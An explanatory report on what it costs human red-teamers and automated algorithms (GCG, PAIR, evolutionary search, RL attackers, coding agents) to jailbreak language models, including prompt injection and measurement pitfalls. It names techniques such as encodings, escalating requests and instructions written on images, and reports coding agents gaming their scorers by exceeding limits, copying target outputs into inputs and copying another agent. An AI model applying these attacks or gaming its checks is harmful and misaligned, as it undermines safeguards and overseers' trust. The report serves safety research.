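# Human Red-Teamers and Automated Attacks: What It Costs to Break an AI Model's Safety Training

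## What does it mean to break safety training, and in what units is the cost counted?

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses. In AI the target is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon or writing malware. Red-teamers look for inputs, called jailbreaks, that get the model to help anyway. Some people write jailbreaks by hand, and others run algorithms that search for them.

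The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tried (UKTN, *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds*, 2025). Asking whether a model can be broken therefore tells you little, so researchers now ask how much effort it takes. They judge a model to be more robust if breaking it takes more effort.

### How a model learns to refuse

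A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of internet text. This pre-training gives it a wide range of abilities, some of them harmful. The developer then trains it on example answers that people wrote, and after that by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes this as the usual pipeline. Safety training is the part of these later stages that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules.

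OpenAI's older models learned to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) calls this a refusal boundary and shows that it is brittle. The researchers asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic compound in two wordings. The model fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise but refused the blunter one.

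OpenAI's newer safety training method, introduced with GPT-5, grades the answer instead of the request. The reward is a helpfulness score *h* multiplied by a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. In an experiment where only the safety training differed, the newer method gave safer answers to prompts with both innocent and harmful uses, and did about as well as the old one on openly malicious prompts. The newer method also makes breaks harder to measure, because a model may now give a vague, partial answer that is neither a refusal nor a break.

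Under either method, safety training changes the probabilities of a model's responses. A model normally picks each token by a weighted random draw, and safety training makes a refusal the most likely continuation of a harmful request, but other continuations remain possible. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. They sent it 50 harmful requests in plain wording, without a jailbreak. On a single try, none of the requests got a harmful answer. When they sent each request 100 times, an automated grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, while an informal manual check put the share at 42%. They hypothesize that safety training suppresses harmful answers without eliminating them. The 50% figure can't be assumed to hold for a large current model.

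One reason for the leakiness may be that safety training mostly affects the start of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argued this, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats it as established that a safety-trained model differs from its base model almost only in the first few tokens of output. If those tokens express agreement, the model is unlikely to return to refusing later in the answer. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found something similar in a one-billion-parameter model, where refusal depended on a few directions in the model's internal activity. Labunets traced this to training examples in which nearly all the refusals began alike. Training with more varied openings made refusal harder to remove.

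### Two failure modes, as described in 2023

The standard account of why jailbreaks exist comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which is more than three years old. The paper studied GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both long out of date, and proposed two failure modes.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe, and an attacker can set these goals against each other. One such attack tells the model to begin its answer by agreeing enthusiastically. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal is then very unlikely to follow. When the researchers replaced the enthusiastic opening with "Hello!", the attack on GPT-4 stopped working.

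The other is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more ground than safety training, so a model has abilities that its safety training never touched. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and GPT-4 answered them. It had presumably learned to read Base64 in pre-training, but had probably never seen an example of refusing a request in that form. Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on all 32 requests that the researchers took from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. Wei and colleagues also argued that scale alone would not help, because bigger models still have competing objectives and have more abilities for safety training to miss.

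The two categories are still in use, although the models have since been replaced. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks by them. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a model with much newer safety training, gave way to combinations of techniques that it mostly resisted when they were used one at a time, although their test had only 70 prompts. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance: the model's answer changes with the wording of a request even though the harmful intent stays the same.

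### Filters around the model

Developers' safeguards now include filters and monitors around the model as well as its safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic in which one filter reads the user's input and another reads the answer token by token and can cut it off partway. On a set of automated jailbreak attempts, the model refused more than 95% with the filters and 14% without them. The filters also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by 23.7%.

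An attacker now has to get past the input filter, the model's own refusal and the output filter. Breaking the model alone can therefore cost far less than breaking the product that contains it.

### Kinds of attack

In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's interests. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and uses "direct prompt injection" for users' own attempts to override an application's instructions.

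Most jailbreaks work on some requests and fail on others. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues worry about these most, since a novice following a long technical process needs many correct answers in a row. The threshold for calling a jailbreak universal varies between studies. Sharma and colleagues required answers to all ten of their questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) used eight questions and half of the unguarded model's score.

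Answer quality matters because some jailbreaks also make the model worse at the task. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss across 28 jailbreaks. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Developers therefore cannot rely on a jailbreak to degrade a strong model's answers.

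Attackers also differ in what they can see. With white-box access, they can see the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. With black-box access, they see only the outputs, which may be text alone or may include the probability the model gave each token. Those probabilities help automated attacks a good deal. A threat model specifies in advance who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and what resources they can use.

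A static attack is fixed beforehand, like a list of jailbreaks that worked last year. An adaptive attack changes in response to what the target does. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences meant to stop prompt injection, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

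### Three ways to count the same successes

Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of cases in which the attack worked, but a "case" can mean different things. Suppose a test has two scenarios, each a complete set-up with its own safeguards, and the attacker has three goals in each scenario and ten attempts at each goal. The ASR could then be calculated over 2 scenarios, 6 goals or 60 attempts.

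| Scenario | Request | Attempts | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry tutor | A | 10 | 5 |
| Chemistry tutor | B | 10 | 0 |
| Chemistry tutor | C | 10 | 0 |
| Email assistant | D | 10 | 1 |
| Email assistant | E | 10 | 0 |
| Email assistant | F | 10 | 0 |

The ASR has three correct values here, depending on the unit counted. It is 10% per attempt (6 out of 60) and 33% per request (2 out of 6), if a request counts as broken when any attempt succeeds. The same rule gives 100% per scenario.

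The gap widens with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Nguyen and colleagues note that at *p* = 1%, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), an international expert review, reports that skilled attackers succeed about half the time when they get ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time.

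Researchers have come to wrong conclusions by comparing attacks that were given different numbers of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a 2023 study that reported a success rate of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an older one. The study had drawn 392 responses per request for the new attack and judged it by the best one, but had drawn only one response per request for the older attack. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each with the randomness turned up, and reached 83%. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model, under a slightly different grader.

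The choice of grader can affect the result even more than the counting method. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. A grader that only looked for refusal phrases scored the attack at 96.0%, while one that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing scored it at 2.7%. On one of the three models, most of the answers they checked only translated the request back into English.

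### Who attacks, and what they spend

Attacks come from skilled individuals, crowds and algorithms. The individuals work alone or in small teams, as the AI Security Institute's testers do. Crowds compete for prizes. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to take part, and Nasr and colleagues drew more than 500. The algorithms range from gradient-based searches to language models that write and revise jailbreaks. These categories can overlap. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a mixed method in which people write the first attacks and a machine generates more from them. A crowd's result may also be the work of its two or three best members.

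Each source has a natural unit of cost, and none of the units suits all three.

- **Queries.** A query is one input sent to the target. Queries are easy to count, but two attacks with equal counts can differ widely in computation, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, because one may run helper models or compute gradients on the side. The numbers can also get very large: one well-known gradient attack makes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to tune a single string of 20 tokens.
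- **FLOPs.** Floating-point operations are the arithmetic steps a computer performs. They put different algorithms on one scale. A person typing at a keyboard uses almost none, apart from those the target spends on answering.
- **Hours of work.** This is the obvious unit for people, and a soft one. Sharma and colleagues had to estimate their crowd's effort from usage logs and arrived at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. An expert's hour and a beginner's hour also count the same. The AI Security Institute uses time too: UKTN gives the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak as minutes in earlier tests and several hours in later ones, a rise of roughly 40-fold.
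- **Dollars.** Money can join the other units, through wages on one side and the rental price of computers on the other. Prize money is a poor guide. The $15,000 that Anthropic offered for a universal jailbreak shows what a break was worth to Anthropic, which need not be what it costs an attacker.

The total also depends on which costs are counted. Fixed cost is what an attacker spends before the first attack on training an attacker model, building tools or acquiring skill. Search cost is what it takes to find an attack the first time, and reuse cost is what it takes to use it again. Suppose an attacker spends $2,000 on tools and eight hours, at $100 an hour, finding a universal jailbreak that costs five cents per use. The first harmful answer costs $2,800.05, but the average over a thousand answers is $2.85. If every request instead needed its own eight-hour search, the same thousand answers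 would cost $802,050. If the attacker posts a universal jailbreak online, the next person pays only the five cents per use.

Skill is hard to count as a cost. An expert may have spent years learning how models fail, but that time is already spent whichever model the expert attacks next, so one more attack can take just an afternoon. Developing an algorithm is a fixed cost in the same way, and a fair comparison has to treat the two alike.

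### The question

If a developer reports that an algorithm needs a certain number of FLOPs to break its model's safety training, that figure describes only one method. Safety depends on the least effort that any available method requires, so the algorithm's figure is only an upper bound on that minimum. Does it overstate what a skilled person needs, and if so, by how much?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of compute because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how hard it was, so their results don't show whether human or automated attacks are cheaper. Comparing the costs requires the same target, the same definition of success and a unit that covers both hours and FLOPs. Automated attacks could turn out to be cheaper, since an algorithm that breaks a model for ten dollars costs less than an expert who needs an afternoon.

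## How do automated attacks search, and what do they spend?

Nasr and colleagues describe every adaptive attack as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes one or more inputs, scores them by how close they came to the goal, selects the best, and updates the method for generating the next inputs. A person who rewords a refused request and tries again is following the same loop, using judgement instead of an algorithm's formulas.

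Automated attacks differ mostly in how they propose prompts and how they score them. Scoring tends to use the most compute because it requires running the target model and often a second model to grade the reply. The scoring method also determines what access the attacker needs.

| Family | What it proposes | Feedback it needs | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient search | Swaps of single tokens in a short string | Gradients, and the probability of a chosen answer | White-box |
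| Rewriting by a language model | A new prompt in ordinary language | The target's reply and a grade | Black-box |
| Repeated sampling | Random variations on a prompt | Whether any try worked | Black-box |
| Evolutionary search | Mutations of earlier attempts | The reply and a graded score | Black-box |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts from an attacker model that keeps training | A reward for each prompt | Black-box |
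| Coding agents | Changes to the attack program itself | Test results for each version | Either |

### Gradient search

The best-known automated jailbreak is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It adds a short string of tokens to a harmful request and tunes the string until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Since safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, the harmful content then tends to follow. GCG minimises the loss −log *p*(*t* | *x*), where *x* is the request plus the string and *t* is an opening that agrees to the request. The loss is zero when the model is certain to begin with *t*.

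Tokens come from a fixed list, so the algorithm can't adjust one slightly along the gradient, as it could with the pixels of an image. It uses the gradient only to guess which single-token swaps look promising, then tests a batch of them by running the model, keeps the best, and repeats. This attack used the 256,000 queries mentioned earlier. "Queries" is slightly misleading, because the attacker must have the model's weights and runs them all on their own computers, where no developer can notice the activity or close the account.

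Zou's team tested GCG on two small open models of the time. Tuning a separate string for each of 100 requests broke 99% of the requests on Vicuna-7B and 56% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They also tuned a single string on 25 requests, then tried it on 100 requests that the search had not used. It worked on 98% of them on Vicuna and 84% on Llama-2. The search can take as many as 6.4 million evaluations because it tests each swap on up to 25 requests, but once the string is found, each use takes one query.

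Strings tuned on open models also worked on closed ones, succeeding on 87.9% of requests for GPT-3.5, 53.6% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. This suggested GCG could work without white-box access to the target, although later tests found much lower transfer rates. Nasr's team call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. They used gradients against only one of the twelve defences they tested, and that attack succeeded 96% of the time.

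### Attacker models that rewrite prompts

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, a method that automates what people do by hand. One language model, the attacker, writes a jailbreak, and the target model answers it. A judge model marks the answer as a success or a failure, and the attacker uses the whole exchange to write a new version. PAIR runs 30 of these conversations in parallel for three rounds each, so it sends the target at most 90 queries per request. On Vicuna-13B it found jailbreaks in 34 seconds on average, for less than $0.03.

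The headline measure, queries per success, excludes the queries PAIR used on requests where it failed. The last column below includes them, counting 90 for each failed request.

| Target | Requests broken | Queries per success, as reported | Queries per success, counting failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
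| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 | about 2,200 |

Llama-2 is about a hundred times as hard to break as Vicuna by the corrected figure, but less than six times as hard by the reported one. PAIR never succeeded against Claude 2.1, so its queries per success can't be calculated for that model. The same problem affects any attack whose average covers only successes.

Chao and colleagues also ran GCG with its usual 256,000 queries per request. It succeeded on 56% of requests against Vicuna-13B but only 2% against Llama-2-7B. Zou and colleagues had reported 56% for Llama-2-7B. The two teams used different requests and tests of success, which may explain the gap. PAIR's prompts, which are in ordinary language, also worked better on other models than GCG's did. Of the prompts written to break Vicuna, 27% of PAIR's worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's.

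TAP (Tree of Attacks), which appeared a couple of months after PAIR, arranges the rewrites as a branching tree. It seems only modestly more effective than PAIR. In *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), TAP succeeded on an average of 45.6% of requests across eight models, and PAIR on 42.1%.

### Repeated sampling, and learning what to sample

An attacker can also skip the update step and just keep trying. *Claudini* (2026), which studies attack algorithms written by AI agents, describes one such method, Best-of-N jailbreaking, as sampling independent random alterations of a prompt and picking the most successful. The attacker only needs to recognise a success and can run all the tries at once, but failed tries don't improve later ones. If each try works with probability *p*, the attacker needs 1/*p* tries on average.

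In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much an automated attack improves when it learns from earlier attempts. They started with an existing method that picks a harmful request and a jailbreak tactic at random from large collections and has a language model combine them into an attack. Over 10,000 tries on Llama-3-70B, 8.8% of the attacks worked. They then added a tiny neural network, with about 2,200 weights, that learned from the judge's verdicts which combinations to try next, and the success rate per attempt rose to 45.0%.

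A run against that target took 100 to 120 GPU-hours, and the random method took about as long. Each success therefore took an average of seven or eight GPU-minutes with random choice and about one and a half with learning. But many of the extra successes were new ways of getting answers to the same requests. The 4,500 successful attacks with learning covered 1,052 different requests, while the random method's 876 covered 864. A more exploratory setting of the network succeeded on only 15.5% of attempts but got answers to 1,321 different requests, so an attacker who wants many different harmful answers would need less GPU time for each one with that setting.

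The learning also depended on human work that isn't included in the GPU-hours. The collection held 13,311 tactics mined from the internet. Zymet and colleagues didn't have to pay for them, and an attacker wouldn't either, because the collection is public.

### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search keeps a pool of earlier attempts, alters some of them and puts the results back in the pool. In Nasr and colleagues' version, Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a selection of past attempts, with the target's responses and a score for each, and uses them to write eight new attempts per round. The pool keeps good attempts of different lengths and styles, so that variants of one early success don't fill it.

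They used this search for prompt injection in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI assistant handles messages, files and travel bookings. They allowed up to 800 queries per scenario. Across 32 pairings of a model with a defence (or with none), the median number of queries in a successful search ranged from 13 to 110. The search succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, with a median of 13 queries. It succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini, in 75% of scenarios without a defence (median 58 queries) and in 47% under one of the defences (median 73.5).

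These medians also exclude failed scenarios, each of which could use up to 800 queries. Longer searches would probably not have made many of them succeed, because most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Results varied a lot between runs, so several short searches may work better than one long search with the same total number of queries.

### Training the attacker

Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model to write better attacks. The model writes prompts, receives a reward when they work, and becomes more likely to write similar ones. Much of the spending is the fixed cost of training, which is high, but the trained model can then attack many requests in a few tries each.

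Jailbreak-R1, for example, began as a seven-billion-parameter open model. Guo and colleagues first trained it on 2,000 examples based on jailbreaks people had used, then rewarded it for varied, on-topic prompts, and finally for prompts that worked. They used a cluster of eight GPUs. The trained model succeeded on an average of 65% of requests across eight target models, ranging from 89.5% on Vicuna-7B to 36% on Claude 3.5. It needed 2.05 attempts per success, with a cap of five.

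A version trained without the human-derived examples needed only 1.72 attempts per success but succeeded on fewer requests (55.9%). If these averages leave out failed requests, and each of those used all five attempts, then counting them reverses the order, with the full version needing about 4.7 attempts per success and the other about 5.7.

Nasr's team trained their attacker against each defence separately. The attacker started as a model with no safety training and received the methods section of the paper proposing the defence. For each test case it had 32 sessions of five attempts, or 160 queries. It reached a 100% success rate against two defences that had used adversarial training examples. Against Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector, the first prompts all failed. Midway through training a few partly worked, and the attacker quickly refined those into a reliable attack. An evaluation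 that stopped after the early rounds would have rated the defence as strong.

### Coding agents that write the attack

In all of these methods, people wrote the search procedure and the computer ran it. In 2026, researchers began using coding agents, which are language models that edit and run programs by themselves, to develop the procedure too. The agent changes the attack program, checks the results, and changes it again.

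Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a program containing nine known jailbreak techniques and let it rewrite any part of the program. Each version ran for five minutes against a set of target models, and three judge models voted on the answers. Claude kept a change if the overall score went up. Success rate made up 60% of the score, and variety and coverage made up the rest.

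They ran the method twice:

- **Against four mid-range models.** The run found 579 jailbreaks in 36 cycles for $41, or about seven cents each.
- **Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, two better-defended models.** The run found 258 jailbreaks in 150 cycles for $75, or about 29 cents each.

The whole process took about 15 hours and $116 in model usage fees. These totals exclude the human work behind the nine starting techniques, and the dollar figure also excludes the coding agent's cost if it was billed separately.

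Gautam and colleagues then turned each run's successes into a fixed set of 200 prompts and replayed them on eleven models. On the five models that neither run had attacked, the prompts from the cheaper run worked 40% of the time on average, compared with 23% for the best existing collection. Their success rate ranged from 88% on GPT-4.1-mini to 3% on GPT-5.2. The second run's prompts did better on strong models, working 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini, but the agent had developed them against those two models. On GPT-5.2, which it hadn't attacked, they worked 8.5% of the time.

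On GPT-5.4, a prompt that had worked once worked again only about 29% of the time, because the model's answers vary. An attacker reusing such a prompt would need three or four tries on average.

The agent succeeded more often when it had more freedom to write code. With GPT-4.1 as the target, the researchers compared three levels of freedom over 30 cycles each. In the later cycles, an agent that could only adjust numbers succeeded in 46% of attempts. One that could also add new prompt templates reached 64%, and one that could change anything reached 79%. This is good evidence that testing with a fixed attack program underestimates what the same budget can achieve, although it comes from a single target that isn't among the hardest.

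*Claudini* applies the same idea to gradient attacks. The researchers gave coding agents a library of more than 30 published methods, mostly derived from GCG, and asked them to write better ones. They gave every method the same compute budget, which counts the arithmetic used to run the attack but not the compute the agents used to write it.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the model labeled a harmful request as safe. The agent developed its methods on one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 3 × 10^17 FLOPs per attack. The best published method got 48% of these requests past the model. In two runs from scratch, Claude Opus 4.6 developed quite different algorithms, which got 75% and 80% past it.

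The other target, Meta-SecAlign-70B, is a model that Meta trained to resist prompt injection. The agents developed their algorithms on three small models rather than on this target, and the task was to make each model output random strings of tokens. The best of these algorithms then made Meta-SecAlign print a word of the attacker's choice in all 50 test cases, using 10^18 FLOPs per case. The best published method succeeded in 82%, even after automated tuning.

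Those gains are real, but the model could also be broken without a large compute budget. Nasr's evolutionary search had already broken it in 96% of AgentDojo scenarios, with a median of 37 queries and no access to its weights. The two attacks were tested on different tasks, so we can't use these results to calculate how many times more resources one attack needs than the other.

### What the agents owed to earlier methods

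The agents in *Claudini* mostly recombined published ideas and tuned their settings. To test how much the library mattered, the researchers removed it, left the agents with plain GCG and an internet connection, and measured the loss on the random-token task, where lower is better.

| Method | Loss with the library | Loss with GCG and internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
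| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |
| Best published method, untuned | 3.78 | – |
| Best published method, tuned automatically | 1.70 | – |

Without the library, Opus 4.6 still beat the original version of the best published method, but not the tuned version. It did so partly by finding another published method online. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings and made little progress.

The agents' search cost was low because they built on several years of human research, which was free to them. This hardly matters for a forecast of what attackers will spend, since the papers are public and free to attackers too. It matters more for a comparison of people with machines, because an agent that starts from 30 human inventions doesn't clearly show what a machine can do alone. The researchers suspect that their own set-up held the agents back, because it made them run a whole attack to test each idea,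 where a person would try out half-formed ideas and look at why they failed.

### A yes-or-no signal gives the search nothing to climb

When a model refuses two prompts, a score that records only success or failure gives both zero, even if one almost worked. The search then has no basis for building on the better prompt. Nasr and colleagues point out that a binary score effectively turns their evolutionary search into a random one.

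Attack designers work around this in different ways. GCG uses the probability of the agreeable opening, which rises long before the model gives it. Nasr's evolutionary search uses a critic model to grade each attempt from 1 to 10. PAIR's judge returns only yes or no, but the attacker model also receives the text of the reply. A partial or hesitant refusal gives it more information than an outright one.

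Guo's team instead retrained the target model on harmful answers to make three weakened versions, then trained Jailbreak-R1 against the weakest first. When they trained it directly against the intact model, successes were too rare for the reward to rise steadily.

Yes-or-no feedback can still be enough if successes are common. Zymet's network learned only from this feedback, but random choice already worked on 8.8% of attempts, so the network had hundreds of successes to learn from. If random attempts worked once in a million, 10,000 tries would most likely produce none, and the network would have nothing to learn from. Gautam's agent had a milder version of this problem on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, where its starting techniques stalled at a 1–2% success rate. It improved only after it turned to ciphers and to very long prompts full of harmless examples.

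The resources an automated attack needs depend heavily on what the target reveals. A developer who hides the model's output probabilities and returns the same short refusal every time can make a search much harder without making the model any less likely to answer the right prompt. A person who can guess that prompt isn't affected in the same way.

### An imperfect scorer gets gamed

An automated search raises the score it is given, whether or not that score measures real success. When Nasr's team attacked StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, their score rewarded the attacker for making a target phrase more likely. The attacker model learned to repeat the phrase many times. This raised the score because language models tend to echo repeated text, but it revealed little about the defence.

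Coding agents have more room for this because they can change the program around the attack. In one *Claudini* experiment, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions. It then began lengthening the attack string beyond the allowed size and starting each run from the previous run's best result, which got around the compute limit. Its score improved sharply, but its results on unseen cases did not. In the random-token task, GPT-5.5 took only eight attempts to find a shortcut, which was to put the required output into the starting input. In another run, it copied from a Claude agent working on the same machines, and the researchers had to rewind the run.

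Crude scorers make mistakes even when no attack is exploiting them. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) followed GCG's early practice of checking replies only for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Chao's team compared six automatic judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 examples. The phrase-matching judge wrongly counted 23% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, the judge they chose for PAIR, did so for only 7%, but it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks.

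Both kinds of error distort the query count. A false success ends the search early, so the model looks easier to break than it is. A missed success makes the search continue after an attack has already worked, so PAIR's query counts may well be too high.

More accurate scoring costs more money. Gautam's team first used a published grading scheme that counted discussing a harmful topic as helping with it, and only 66.5% of the jailbreaks it reported were real. Their replacement raised that to 91.3%, measured against human labels, but using three judge models to grade every answer took between 54% and 72% of the budget in each run. Nasr's team also checked all their attacks by hand, which adds hours of work that a query count doesn't include.

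## How do people find jailbreaks, alone and in crowds?

A one-line refusal doesn't show a person how close the attempt came to working, so people guess why it was refused and use the next attempt to test the guess. The model may have reacted to a single word or recognised the trick, or a filter may have stopped the message before it reached the model. Each guess calls for a different next attempt, and one or two tries may be enough to rule it out. GCG can't form and test guesses this way, and PAIR's attacker model can do so only by rewording the prompt.

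For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people about how they attack language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, when ChatGPT was only weeks old. They first approached the people who posted most about jailbreaks online, then asked each one for more names. The group included research scientists, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Most of them attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun.

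Most of the non-professionals estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and occasionally a day if they planned to write about it. At $100 an hour, 15 minutes costs $25 and an afternoon perhaps $400. But the estimates were from memory, and they came from people who had become known for succeeding. The models of that winter also had much weaker safeguards than today's best-defended models.

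### How skilled people work

Few of the interviewees planned an attack in advance. They tried something, looked at the response and worked out the next step, relying on intuition built up over many earlier attempts. One described the skill as making "snap judgments about what techniques will work". The same person checked each answer for problems, then worked out what in the prompt had caused them.

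Some interviewees tested their guesses more deliberately. They gave a model a secret and an instruction never to reveal it, then tried to get the secret out. Because they had written the instruction, they could tell for certain whether an attack had worked. They also learned how much weight the model gave to one instruction over another. One interviewee asked the model how to reword a request that had failed.

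A person has more options in a conversation than in a single prompt. One interviewee wanted a model to explain how to turn all the matter on Earth into paper clips. The interviewee began by asking how to get more paper clips, then asked for larger and larger amounts. In this technique, which Inie and colleagues call escalating, the attacker gets the model to comply with a small request and then asks for slightly more at each turn.

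Skilled people also give up on a conversation early. A model's answer depends on everything said so far, so one mistake affects the rest of the conversation. One interviewee described a story to which the model had added werewolves. No further instruction would get rid of them, so the interviewee had to go back to the point before they appeared. Other interviewees started a fresh session for the same reason.

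Inie and colleagues sorted what they heard into 12 strategies and 35 narrower techniques, and noticed that the techniques went out of date sooner. A particular wording may fail on next month's model while the idea behind it still works, and someone who understands the idea can write a new version in minutes. This understanding is most of what a skilled person can reuse on a new model, and a stored list of jailbreaks doesn't include it.

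Much of what people know about jailbreaking comes from other people. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes an experiment with experts and novices, in which 41 of the participants in the expert groups (95.3%) imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree, often reusing the same keywords. Some other participants asked for the harmful content directly, which didn't work. Inie and colleagues, summarising the same experiment, add that people without special training could jailbreak the models, although those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to succeed more often. So part of what looks like individual talent is familiarity with tricks that people share, which is much easier to acquire than years of research experience.

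Automated attacks can copy several of these habits. PAIR reads the target's replies and keeps its conversations short. Some interviewees pressed "regenerate" until the model stopped refusing, which is repeated sampling done by hand. It is harder to automate a person's freedom to switch to an entirely different kind of attack.

### Choosing what to attack

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had run over 80 operations on more than 100 products. The team's paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. Most commercial systems also don't give the access that gradient-based attacks usually need.

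In one operation, the team tested a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused harmful instructions when they were typed, but after trying various techniques, the testers found that it often complied when the same instructions were written on an image. Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalisation fits this well, since the safety training had apparently covered text better than images. An algorithm that searches only over text could not have found this weakness, however much compute it had, because the attack requires an image.

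In another operation, the testers first used prompts in a language with little training data to learn the names of functions inside the application. They then planted a prompt injection that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. They wrote all the prompts by hand. In a third case, a tester could exploit an outdated video-processing component without fooling a model. Counting the queries it takes to jailbreak the underlying model would be a poor measure of either product's security.

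Red-teamers also save effort by knowing which attacks to skip. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that small models often can't read the more advanced encodings, so testing such a model with them would probably waste effort. A generic attack suite runs those tests anyway.

The evidence for all this is professional judgement. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no success rates or hours for comparing simple attacks with gradient attacks on the same product. Fully manual testing became impractical as Microsoft released more products, so the team built PyRIT, a tool that generates prompts, runs published attacks (including PAIR and TAP) and scores the answers. It lets them test more widely and estimate how often a failure recurs, while people still decide what is worth attacking.

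### Crowds

A developer can also invite many people to attack at once and hope that some of them guess well. In 2022, Anthropic had crowdworkers attack its models in conversation. Two projects in 2023 turned the work into a game. In Tensor Trust, players wrote prompts to guard an imaginary bank account and tried to break into one another's. In HackAPrompt, a global competition with ten levels, the goal at almost every level was to make a model print the same short boast. Inie and colleagues suggest that such an artificial goal may have influenced the strategies people chose.

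Later competitions set more realistic goals. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers as sponsors. The targets were agents, models that can act through tools such as databases and payment systems. The organisers built 44 scenarios and ran them with 22 models, whose names they hid from participants. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk that had to keep each patient's records private from other patients, and participants tried to make it hand over another patient's records. In another, the agent sold insulin under a legal price cap of $35 a vial, and participants tried to make it sell at least 1,250 vials for $350 or more.

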